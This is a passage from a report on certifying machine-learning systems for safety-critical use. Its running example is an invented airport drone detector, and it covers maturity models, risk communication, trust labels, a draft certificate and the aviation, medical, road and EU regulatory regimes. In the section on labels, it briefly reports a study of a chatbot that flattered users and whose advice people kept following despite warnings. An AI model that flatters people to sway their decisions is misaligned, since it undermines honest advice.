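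| 5 | Mathematical proofs about components that together guarantee properties of the whole system, and formally verified safety mechanisms |

Darling and colleagues want assessors to rely on measurements instead of checking whether documents exist. They say each measurement should produce a number with clear thresholds, and that number should lead to an action, such as alerting an operator. Where possible, the measurement method should come with a mathematical guarantee. The measurements together should cover the system's whole life, since a single one may be useful only at some stages.

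Their example is uncertainty estimation. Developers can use it to find gaps in the data, set pass marks for tests, trigger a fallback during operation and later detect a deteriorating sensor. It could also appear in a requirement such as "system must maintain uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather conditions". This last use is risky because a model that was confidently wrong would meet the requirement.

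The framework goes further than a documentation checklist, and an empty cell would make it easy to see that nobody had examined something. But a certifier should be careful about drawing conclusions from the scores. Sandia's separate Trust Calibration Maturity Model is for explaining a system's trustworthiness to users.

A model can reach a high maturity level and still pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose the developer provides a statistical guarantee that the illustrative detector will recognise 90 percent of drones, and checks this across the whole operational domain. With suitable monitors, the detector would meet the description of level 4, which does not specify how good the guaranteed performance must be. It would still miss two drones a year and cause a collision every 500 years, 20 times the tolerable rate.

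The numerical thresholds that Darling and colleagues want between levels might prevent this. But then a level would reflect both how thoroughly someone had assessed the detector and how well it performed. An airport told that a detector had dropped from level 4 to level 3 would not know whether the tests or the results were poor. The older Sandia scale for simulations kept the two separate, which seems wiser. The assessor can report the level alongside the measured miss rate and the limit.

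Levels are also hard to compare across characteristics, which Darling and colleagues list as an open problem. At the fifth level for privacy, the airport might want proof that the system deletes all recordings after 30 days, and engineers can probably prove that about a short piece of ordinary software. At the same level for recognising drones, somebody would first have to define a drone's appearance mathematically, which nobody knows how to do. Averaging the two levels would be meaningless, because a 5 for privacy could take a week's work while a 5 for recognition is not yet achievable.

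It would help to score every characteristic by the same criteria. Sandia's scale for explanations, for example, ties each level to the consequence of the use, the independence of the reviewers and the number of strong assumptions. A score of 3 would then mean similar care for every characteristic, though still not similar safety. The certifier could use the hazard analysis to set a minimum level for each cell before anyone awards a score, and not allow a high score in one cell to make up for a low score in another.

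Used this way, maturity levels help a certifier find missing work, but approving the model still requires a safety case, because only its argument connects the evidence to the tolerable rate.

### When objectives conflict

Sometimes improving one property makes another worse. Darling and colleagues mention that making a system more transparent may reduce its accuracy, and that protecting privacy may make the system harder to explain. If the airport deleted its recordings sooner to protect passers-by, investigators would have less to study after a missed drone. The most common conflict for a detector is between misses and false alarms, because lowering the score at which it raises an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms.

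Multi-objective optimisation starts by ruling out inferior options. If lower is better on every count, option *x* dominates option *y* when

*f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every objective *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) < *f*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one

The analyst discards every option that another dominates. The options left over form what mathematicians call the Pareto front, and none of them is better than another on every count. Here are four invented versions of the detector, using the earlier illustrative assumptions that one missed drone in 1,000 leads to a collision and that one needless runway closure in five million leads to a fatal accident:

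| Version | Missed drones a year | False alarms a year | Collisions | Accidents from closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 500 | One in 2,500 years | One in 10,000 years |
| B | 0.2 | 1,000 | One in 5,000 years | One in 5,000 years |
| C | 0.25 | 1,400 | One in 4,000 years | One in about 3,600 years |
| D | 0.1 | 2,000 | One in 10,000 years | One in 2,500 years |

Version B is better than C on both counts, which rules out C. The method does not establish which of the other three is best. D is the only one that meets the collision limit, but its closures cause an accident every 2,500 years. B has the fewest fatal accidents from both causes combined, one every 2,500 years, but it allows twice as many collisions as the authority tolerates. The authority could accept D, relax the collision limit and accept B, or reject all three and require a second sensor that might reduce both kinds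 of error.

The list also depends on which objectives the analyst includes. If C gave its alarms ten seconds earlier than B, counting warning time would put C back on the list. With seven characteristics to consider, few options would be worse than another on all of them, so the method would eliminate very few.

In practice, developers often make this choice themselves. In the fourth stage of AMLAS, the team picks a model from the Pareto front and records the reason in a log. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of five models that all meet the minimum accuracy for ten kinds of object, each best at a different kind. They note that the best choice may differ between the countryside and the city. A sensible engineer might set the alarm threshold to keep false alarms below some figure and note this in the log, but never tell the people affected.

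An engineer can work out what each option would do, but choosing among them means deciding how much extra risk of one kind of accident people should bear to reduce the risk of another, and who pays for the closures. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer the version that annoys customers least. The authority accountable to the public for the outcome should therefore make the choice. The developer should give it every option on the Pareto front, with error rates and their uncertainty, and the authority should record which option it chose, who decided, and why.

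## Telling non-experts what the risk is

Suppose the authority in the airport example rejected all the remaining versions of the detector, and the developer added a radar. An independent tester then flew 1,260 staged drones past the complete system, staff included, and it missed two. False alarms stayed at about 500 a year. Most of the people who have to act on these invented results are not engineers, and each has a different decision to make:

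| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Official who accepts the risk | Whether to sign | Expected accidents, with a range, for this system and for the alternatives |
| Tower controller | What to do at an alarm, and when to stop relying on the system | How many alarms are real, the excluded conditions, the fallback |
| Passengers, crews and neighbours | Whether to accept the arrangement or object | Their own risk, compared with today's |
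| Insurer | What to charge and what to exclude | How often accidents and closures will happen, and which assumptions could fail |
| Court, after an accident | Whether anyone broke the conditions or ignored a known weakness | The exact version, the limits, the untested conditions, the names |

The figures developers usually report for a drone detector are little use to the official, the controller or the insurer. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so the official cannot work out the number of collisions from it. The controller who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on the alarm threshold and on how rare drones are. The area under the curve reflects neither, because it measures how well the detector ranks drones above birds. A detector can have zero calibration error and still never help anyone find a drone. The insurer cannot set a premium from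 any of these measures, because none of them includes a period of time or a harm.

### Wording the figures

Even a correct figure can mislead in the wrong format. A controller might read that 0.02 percent of tracked objects are drones, that the original detector recognises 98 percent of drones, and that it raises an alarm for 0.5 percent of everything else. Few people could work out from these percentages how many alarms are real. Counts are easier to use. Of 100,000 objects, 20 are drones. The detector raises an alarm for nearly all of those 20 and for about 500 other objects, so about 20 in 520 alarms are real.

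Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors got 10 percent right when the information came as probabilities and 46 percent when it came as natural frequencies. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (2017), a review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, found averages of 4 and 24 percent. Most people still got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, so a certificate should state the result ("about 1 alarm in 26 is real") rather than leave readers to calculate it.

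Words convey probability less reliably than numbers. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested such terms on members of the public in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Aviation engineers describe a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour as "extremely improbable", which a passenger could easily take to mean one in a thousand.

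Officials sometimes leave out the range around a figure for fear of looking unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Adding a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, and by less than a vague verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower. The experiments dealt with facts such as unemployment statistics, so the effect might be larger when the figure is a risk of death. Even so, the range seems worth printing, because an official who signs without seeing it does not know what risk they have accepted.

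### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Sandia, propose a chart that shows users how thoroughly an AI system has been examined. They define trust as a user's willingness to let the system's results influence a decision, and trustworthiness as a property of the system, judged for a particular task. They want users' trust in a system to match its trustworthiness.

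An expert who knows the system scores it from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions. Level 1 means the dimension is not addressed, level 2 is basic, level 3 is systematic, and level 4 is comprehensive, including how people and the system perform together. A system must meet every requirement of a level to earn it. Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the chart on two systems. One is ChatGPT with the GPT-4 model, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings from Italy.

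| Dimension | Level 3, condensed | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Systematic tests on the actual task, with some estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Several kinds measured; users told where the system should not be used | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have a roughly correct idea of how the system works | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Safeguards tested by red teams; inputs kept confidential | 2 | 1 |
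| Usability | Tested interface, full training and documentation | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT scored only 2 for performance because its published results were on general science questions, and almost no public test covered nuclear science. PhaseNet scored 3 because researchers had measured it on the right kind of data and estimated the uncertainty. They found that it detects about 80 percent of wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points.

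A system that misses one arrival in five therefore gets the higher performance score, because this dimension, like Sandia's older scale for simulations, measures how well the performance is known, not how good it is. Steinmetz and colleagues state this clearly and want users to see the chart alongside the performance figures. But an airport manager who saw only "performance: 3 out of 4" would almost certainly misread it.

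The usability score carries a similar risk. ChatGPT scores highest for its interface, and a pleasant interface can make people trust a system more without improving its answers. Steinmetz and colleagues also concede that some of the criteria are subjective. They showed that an expert can fill in the chart, but did not measure whether users who saw it trusted the two systems more appropriately.

The chart is most useful for the official and the insurer, who have time to ask why a score is low. A 1 for robustness would prompt them to ask what happens in bad weather. Passengers would need something much simpler.

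### What labels and seals do to trust

Passengers are most likely to come across a certificate as a mark on a sign or website, and researchers disagree about whether such marks raise trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and music recommendation, then asked again after telling them the AI had earned a digital trust label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. The study had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

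In three experiments, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that people trusted labelled AI systems more than unlabelled ones and were more willing to use them. Labels that listed their criteria raised both trust and the intention to use the AI further. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no such effect. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser. The other three groups had a program with no assurance, with a certificate from the German inspection body TÜV, or with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Average trust in the three programs was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, respectively, and the sums invested did not differ significantly. People in the proof group felt they understood the program better than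 those given no assurance, although they had read only a short description of the proof.

The issuer's reputation may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust unchanged, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, although these were the seals they understood least.

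Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, but people respond to a label without knowing what it stands for. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green trustworthiness labels. Their trust followed the colours, although Pfeuffer had assigned them at random and had not explained the criteria for each colour.

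People also assume that a label covers more than its issuer has checked. The Swiss label covers security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the label did not show how often the AI was right, and feared that a label alone could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Tausch and colleagues describe a similar problem from the early days of online shopping, when a seal for a shop's business and security practices led customers to expect better products.

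The greatest danger at an airport is that staff become less watchful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certifying an AI that identified bacterial infestations raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. These effects faded once people had used the system and seen how reliable it was. Certification also helped users of an unreliable version to follow its correct advice more often, though a certified system that did badly fell further short of expectations. Controllers could not learn the example system's reliability from experience, because it misses about one real drone in 30 years, so any loss of vigilance caused by a certificate could last.

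Adding a warning is unlikely to solve this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels disclosing the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. A line on the certificate such as "controllers should remain alert" would probably have just as little effect. The certificate should instead require actions that an inspector can check, such as posting a lookout at a stated time.

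### A single grade

The best argument for a single grade is that most people will not read anything longer. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners a label modelled on the EU's energy label, along with a research paper, a fact sheet and a model card (a standard summary of a model's purpose and test results). The practitioners found the label easier to understand than the other documents, though some misread parts of it. All but one of the 16 had practical experience with AI, so lay readers might find the label harder.

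Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so a poor product could look better without a label. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less, which would give developers a reason to seek certification. Comparable grades might also help buyers reward safer products.

For a high-consequence use, these advantages do not outweigh the loss of information. A grade for the drone detector would have to combine missed drones with needless closures, so whoever designed the scale would decide how to weigh one against the other, and readers would see only a letter. A detector that is excellent at noon and poor at dusk would get a middling grade that is wrong for both. A grade works better for comparing similar products on one property that the same test can measure.

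A seal without levels is safer if it only points to the full certificate. It could read "Certified for drone warnings in daylight at this airport until November 2027", with a link. Naming the system and its use matters because Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found in *How to Certify AI* that, for high-risk uses, people trust certification of the application itself more than certification of the development process or the company's management system.

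The National Academies committee similarly wants to keep people informed of the risks and benefits of these systems, rather than urge them to trust the systems broadly. It proposes that an independent, publicly funded body collect reports of accidents and near misses and regularly publish safety results, as other organizations do with crash-test data. A sceptical passenger could check a seal that linked to these results.

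### A one-page certificate

Here is a draft for the example system. All the details are invented.

| Drone warning system, version 3.0 | |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Warning the tower controller of drones within 2 kilometres of the runway camera, from sunrise to sunset, when visibility is at least 5 kilometres |
| Excluded | Night, poorer visibility, identifying a drone's owner, aiming countermeasures. In excluded conditions the risk stays as it is today |
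| Test result | Missed 2 of 1,260 staged drones |
| Worst known condition | The last half-hour before sunset: missed 2 of 126 drones, and the true figure could be 5 in 100 |
| What the airport must do | Stop take-offs and landings at every alarm. Post a lookout for the last half-hour before sunset. Switch to lookouts at any fault signal. Log every alarm and every drone the system is known to have missed |
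| Assumptions | 20 drones a year, 2 of them in the last half-hour before sunset. One missed drone in 1,000 leads to a collision, which kills 100 people. Misses are no more common on the landing path than elsewhere |
| Not tested | Drones flown to avoid detection; models released after the test; sudden fog with drizzle, which could blind camera and radar together |
| Risk accepted by | The aviation authority's director of safety: name, signature, date |
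| Expires | 12 months after signature, or at once if anyone changes the software, camera or radar, or if the airport counts more than 30 drones in 12 months |

The risk figures, for permitted conditions only, go on the same page:

| | With this system | With lookouts only, as now |
|---|---|---|
| Drones missed here in 100 years | About 3, possibly 10 | About 800 (600 to 1,000) |
| Collisions at 1,000 such airports in 100 years (limit: 10) | About 3, possibly 10 | About 800 (600 to 1,000) |
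| Passenger deaths from collisions per billion journeys | Fewer than 1, possibly 2 | About 160 (120 to 200) |
| Needless runway closures here in a year | About 500 (450 to 550) | About 10 |
| Fatal accidents from those closures at 1,000 such airports in 100 years | About 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The lookout figures assume that lookouts missed 40 of 100 staged drones. Each row uses the same period for both arrangements so that readers don't have to compare one collision in 125 years with one in 31,500, where the larger number is the smaller risk. The ranges cover only chance variation in the tests, so the assumptions need a separate row. For example, if there were 40 drones a year instead of 20, every figure for misses and collisions would double.

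With the system in place, needless closures would cause about three times as many fatal accidents as drone collisions would. An official shown only the miss rate would not know this. The official might still sign, since the two figures combined are far below today's 800 collisions, but could first ask whether controllers can handle closures more safely.

The authority should test the format on the people who will use it before adopting it. It could give the page to 20 controllers and ask them when they must post a lookout, what a fault signal requires, and how many of the year's alarms will be real. They would probably get the last question wrong, because the draft gives the number of needless closures but not the number of real alarms. The authority should then add the line "Expect about 520 alarms a year, of which about 20 will be real."

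The row for untested conditions could change the decision. The tester's drones could not fly in drizzle, so nobody knows how often fog and drizzle would hide a drone from both sensors before staff switched to lookouts. If they hid one drone in 100, as assumed earlier, the expected number of collisions at 1,000 airports would be about 23 instead of 3. An official who read that row could refuse to sign until the developer had excluded all rain and fitted a rain sensor to enforce the exclusion.

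## Which standards ask for this, and who may certify

As of December 2026, no single standard or law requires everything on the illustrative airport's certificate. Most call for some form of risk analysis and testing, but several are still drafts, and nearly all leave someone else to set the acceptable error rate. Who signs also varies by sector, and may be a public authority, a private body or the manufacturer.

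### Aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is needed partly because the usual checks on aircraft software do not work on learned models. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, point out that a single test image can give 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every neuron plays some part in every answer.

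The draft applies learning assurance to every step from collecting the data to installing the model. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still do an ordinary hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for an assurance level stricter than C (A is the strictest). The first issue excludes human factors and information security. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026 as the target for the standard and for separate reports on the two excluded subjects.

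The level C ceiling would probably exclude the example detector, because level C is for failures with major effects and the airport's hazard analysis classed a missed drone as catastrophic, which calls for level A. Aviation practice allows a lower level for one of two independent channels if the other is built to level A. The camera's model might then qualify at level C, but the radar would need conventional software built to level A, and someone would have to show that fog and drizzle do not prevent both sensors from detecting a drone.

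EASA is writing legal requirements at the same time. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's job may be and does not permit learning in service. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, keep traceable records and show that their data represent the operational domain.

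Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. EASA lists safety-related aerodrome equipment among the areas the work will affect, so the drone detector may have to wait for that proposal.

In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which is technical guidance, not law. According to EASA (2026), it adds models that learn by trial and error, systems that use explicit symbols and rules, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Read strictly,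 the second demand would rule out most image detectors, even one that only alerts a controller.

EASA's existing guidance also calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, meeting this objective typically takes theoretical analysis and extensive tests on varied and difficult data. The staged flights could provide some of these tests for the drone detector.

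The FAA has started with individual applications instead of a general standard. Collins asked it to accept a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The company deliberately chose a low-risk function: a failure would be minor (level D), and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger system. The case shows that a learned model can get through the existing process, but it provides little evidence about whether one could be approved for a job where a failure kills people.

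The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational domain
- its expected error in use
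- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

This is a better basis for certification than process evidence alone, because a careful process can still produce a poor detector. But the FAA's list does not cover risk either, because it deals only with the model.

### Medicine and drugs

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

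1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

Model risk combines how much the model influences the decision with how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model picks out low-risk patients who can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone decides, both its influence and the severity of an error are high.

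In the last step, the company decides whether the model is good enough, a judgment that Sandia's older maturity scale for simulations deliberately left out. If it isn't, the company can collect more evidence, add safeguards, reduce the model's influence, change the model or give up the proposed use. An airport could similarly add a radar so that it relies less on the camera. The draft sets no limits on error, and the company assesses its own model, although the FDA encourages it to discuss the plan early.

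A second FDA draft from the same month covers medical devices that contain AI. It calls for a risk assessment that includes users misunderstanding the output, and for test results with confidence intervals for relevant groups of patients. It also covers evidence that the intended users can operate the device and, in some cases, a plan for monitoring its performance. Separate FDA guidance covers planned changes to a model. These recommendations match the earlier steps of a certification well, but they protect only patients whose hospitals use an FDA-reviewed product. Many American hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model, which had not been through such a review.

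### Road vehicles

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It gives developers long lists of things to consider, including passengers, pedestrians, maintenance and the company's safety culture. An independent assessor checks the case, and once the vehicles are in service, the developer tracks indicators that could show a claim in the case to be false. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no road tests. If the airport's developer wrote a case under similar rules, the assessor could find it complete even though it allowed a miss rate of up to 5 percent.

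ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a frozen camera, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a model mistaking a drone for a gull. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's hazards, specify and check the data, test the model, write an assurance argument and plan for monitoring on the road. They choose the target values themselves.

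UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane-keeping on motorways since 2021. In countries that apply it, a national authority approves each type of vehicle after tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The system must monitor whether the driver is available to take over, and the manufacturer must report safety-critical events. The broader UN draft on automated driving, which Britain's transport department cited in June 2026, adds a safety case to the audit, tests and reporting. Neither the regulation nor the draft requires that, before approval, a crash rate be measured over enough miles to be statistically convincing.

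In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. The National Academies committee notes that the FAA usually gets involved early in development, while the car safety regulator, NHTSA, more often gets involved near the end. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving authorities to investigate after accidents. It also suggests something like the review boards that approve experiments on people, with repeated reviews as the plan changes.

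### Rules for all sectors

The EU's *AI Act* covers many industries, and the uses it classes as high-risk include safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. For such systems the Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must test each system against measures and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. They must also monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

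The thresholds have no set numerical values. The developer chooses the values and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This partly supports Nessler and colleagues' complaint that an earlier draft contained no testable level of quality.

The Act also requires outside assessors for only some high-risk uses. If a product already needs a private assessor, as many medical devices do, that assessor also checks its AI component against the Act's requirements. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including safety components in road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, the developer carries out the conformity assessment alone. The result is what Carnahan and Phelps call a supplier's declaration, which they consider suitable mainly where failure would do little damage.

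A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Developers who follow one can presume they meet the requirements it covers. These standards were late, so the EU postponed the high-risk obligations. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the separately listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay should give the standards committee time to publish, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

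The same amendment moved AI in machinery almost entirely to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must now extend. Companies can also keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A weak system could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have approached the problem through functional safety, the discipline behind emergency stops and similar protective systems. Its main standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

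| Class | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but additional methods can make up the difference |
| III | No known methods are sufficient |

The report also considers whether the AI makes safety decisions itself, advises on them or only helps engineers during development. Its classification is useful for starting a discussion of the drone detector, which probably belongs in class II if the radar and staff count as additional measures. But a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

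### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Risk | Testing | People | Reporting | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Ordinary hazard assessment; ceiling at level C | Data, trained model and installed model | Outside first issue | Development evidence | Levels A and B; security |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Assessment before approval, then updated | Performance, robustness, data that match the domain | Oversight, explanations, training | Indicators, deviations, records | Rules for individual parts of aviation |
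| FDA, drugs (2025 draft) | Model's influence and the decision's consequence | Plan fixed in advance | Other evidence beside the model | Results and departures from plan | Limits on error |
| FDA, devices (2025 draft) | Includes users' misunderstandings | Results by patient group, with ranges | Tests with intended users | Monitoring plan in some cases | Limits on error |
| UL 4600 | Full safety case | Whatever the case needs | Passengers, pedestrians, staff | Indicators that test the claims | Pass mark |
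| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derived from vehicle hazards | Data and model | Mostly left to other standards | Monitoring on the road | Target values |
| UN Regulation 157 | Audit of safety management | Track and road | Driver's readiness to take over | Safety-critical events | Statistical evidence on crashes |
| EU AI Act | Continuous risk management | Developer's own thresholds | Human oversight | Logs and serious incidents | Numerical limits; outside assessor for most listed uses |
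| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Class of technology and its role | Suggestions only | Suggestions only | None required | Requirements |

The last column shows that, outside aviation, whose older rules set limits per flight hour, the regimes describe how to look for risk but not how much is too much. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says verifiable risk thresholds are what AI regulation is missing, and cites the aircraft software standard DO-178 as proof that they are possible. That comparison goes too far, because DO-178C requires more rigorous development as the consequences of failure get worse but does not set a failure rate for software. The numerical limits apply to the aircraft's systems. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement but would still have to choose the limits for each use.

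### What a certifier needs

Certification can fail even when the certifier follows the rules, as it did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed a private assessor to approve its quality system before it could sell the implants in the EU, and it hired the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never had the implants tested or looked at business records, which might have shown what PIP was buying. PIP was filling many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French health inspectors found out in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

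TÜV Rheinland had examined procedures and documents, and the documents were false. An assessor who certifies a drone detector from the developer's test report also risks relying on false documents. The certifier needs the model file, the training records and the logs, and must be able to arrive without warning. At the airport, an inspector could compare the installed software with the certified version and fly a drone without telling the company the date. If developers are concerned about trade secrets, the certifier can work on their premises under a duty of confidentiality.

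PIP also chose and paid its assessor, as companies do in most private certification. A certifier who refuses too often will lose customers to one who doesn't. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report testing a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

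The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but the changes would be easy to copy together. The developer of the drone detector could pay into a fund run by the aviation authority. The authority would then draw a certifier from an approved list and have another team repeat some of the flights.

A certifier of a learned model needs several kinds of expertise, without which its independence is of little use. At the example airport, the assessors would have to include a statistician to check the test plan, a machine learning specialist to check the data and someone who knows how controllers work. EASA advises aviation authorities to form groups that mix these and other skills, and to ask what they can review directly and what needs an independent assessment. An authority could also test its certifiers by sending five of them the same file with a planted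 fault, such as images from the same flights in both the training and test sets, and checking which of them find it.

Liability is harder to get right. A German woman who had received PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device did not comply. She lost her case in Germany, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. EU medical device rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

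Making certifiers pay for every accident would be too strict. Suppose one certifier approves the drone detector at 500 airports, and the detector just meets the limit of one collision in 10,000 years at each. Using the earlier illustrative values, the certifier would face a claim of about $1 billion every 20 years, even if it did everything right. Few companies would accept the work. It seems fairer to hold certifiers liable for negligence, such as signing without checking the installed version, and to require them to insure against that liability.

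The developer should remain liable for a defective product even if someone has certified it. A new EU directive takes this approach for software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### The July 2026 case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for certifying AI independently. Its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates such certification. The argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones sold with the same claims, they discount all the claims, and a company that has paid for safety work cannot charge for it. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed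 financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

They argue that asking developers to publish more would not fix this. Competitors and people who might sue can use what a company documents about its system's weaknesses, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that keep quiet. Internal safety teams do not solve the problem either, because outsiders cannot see their work and the company can disband them.

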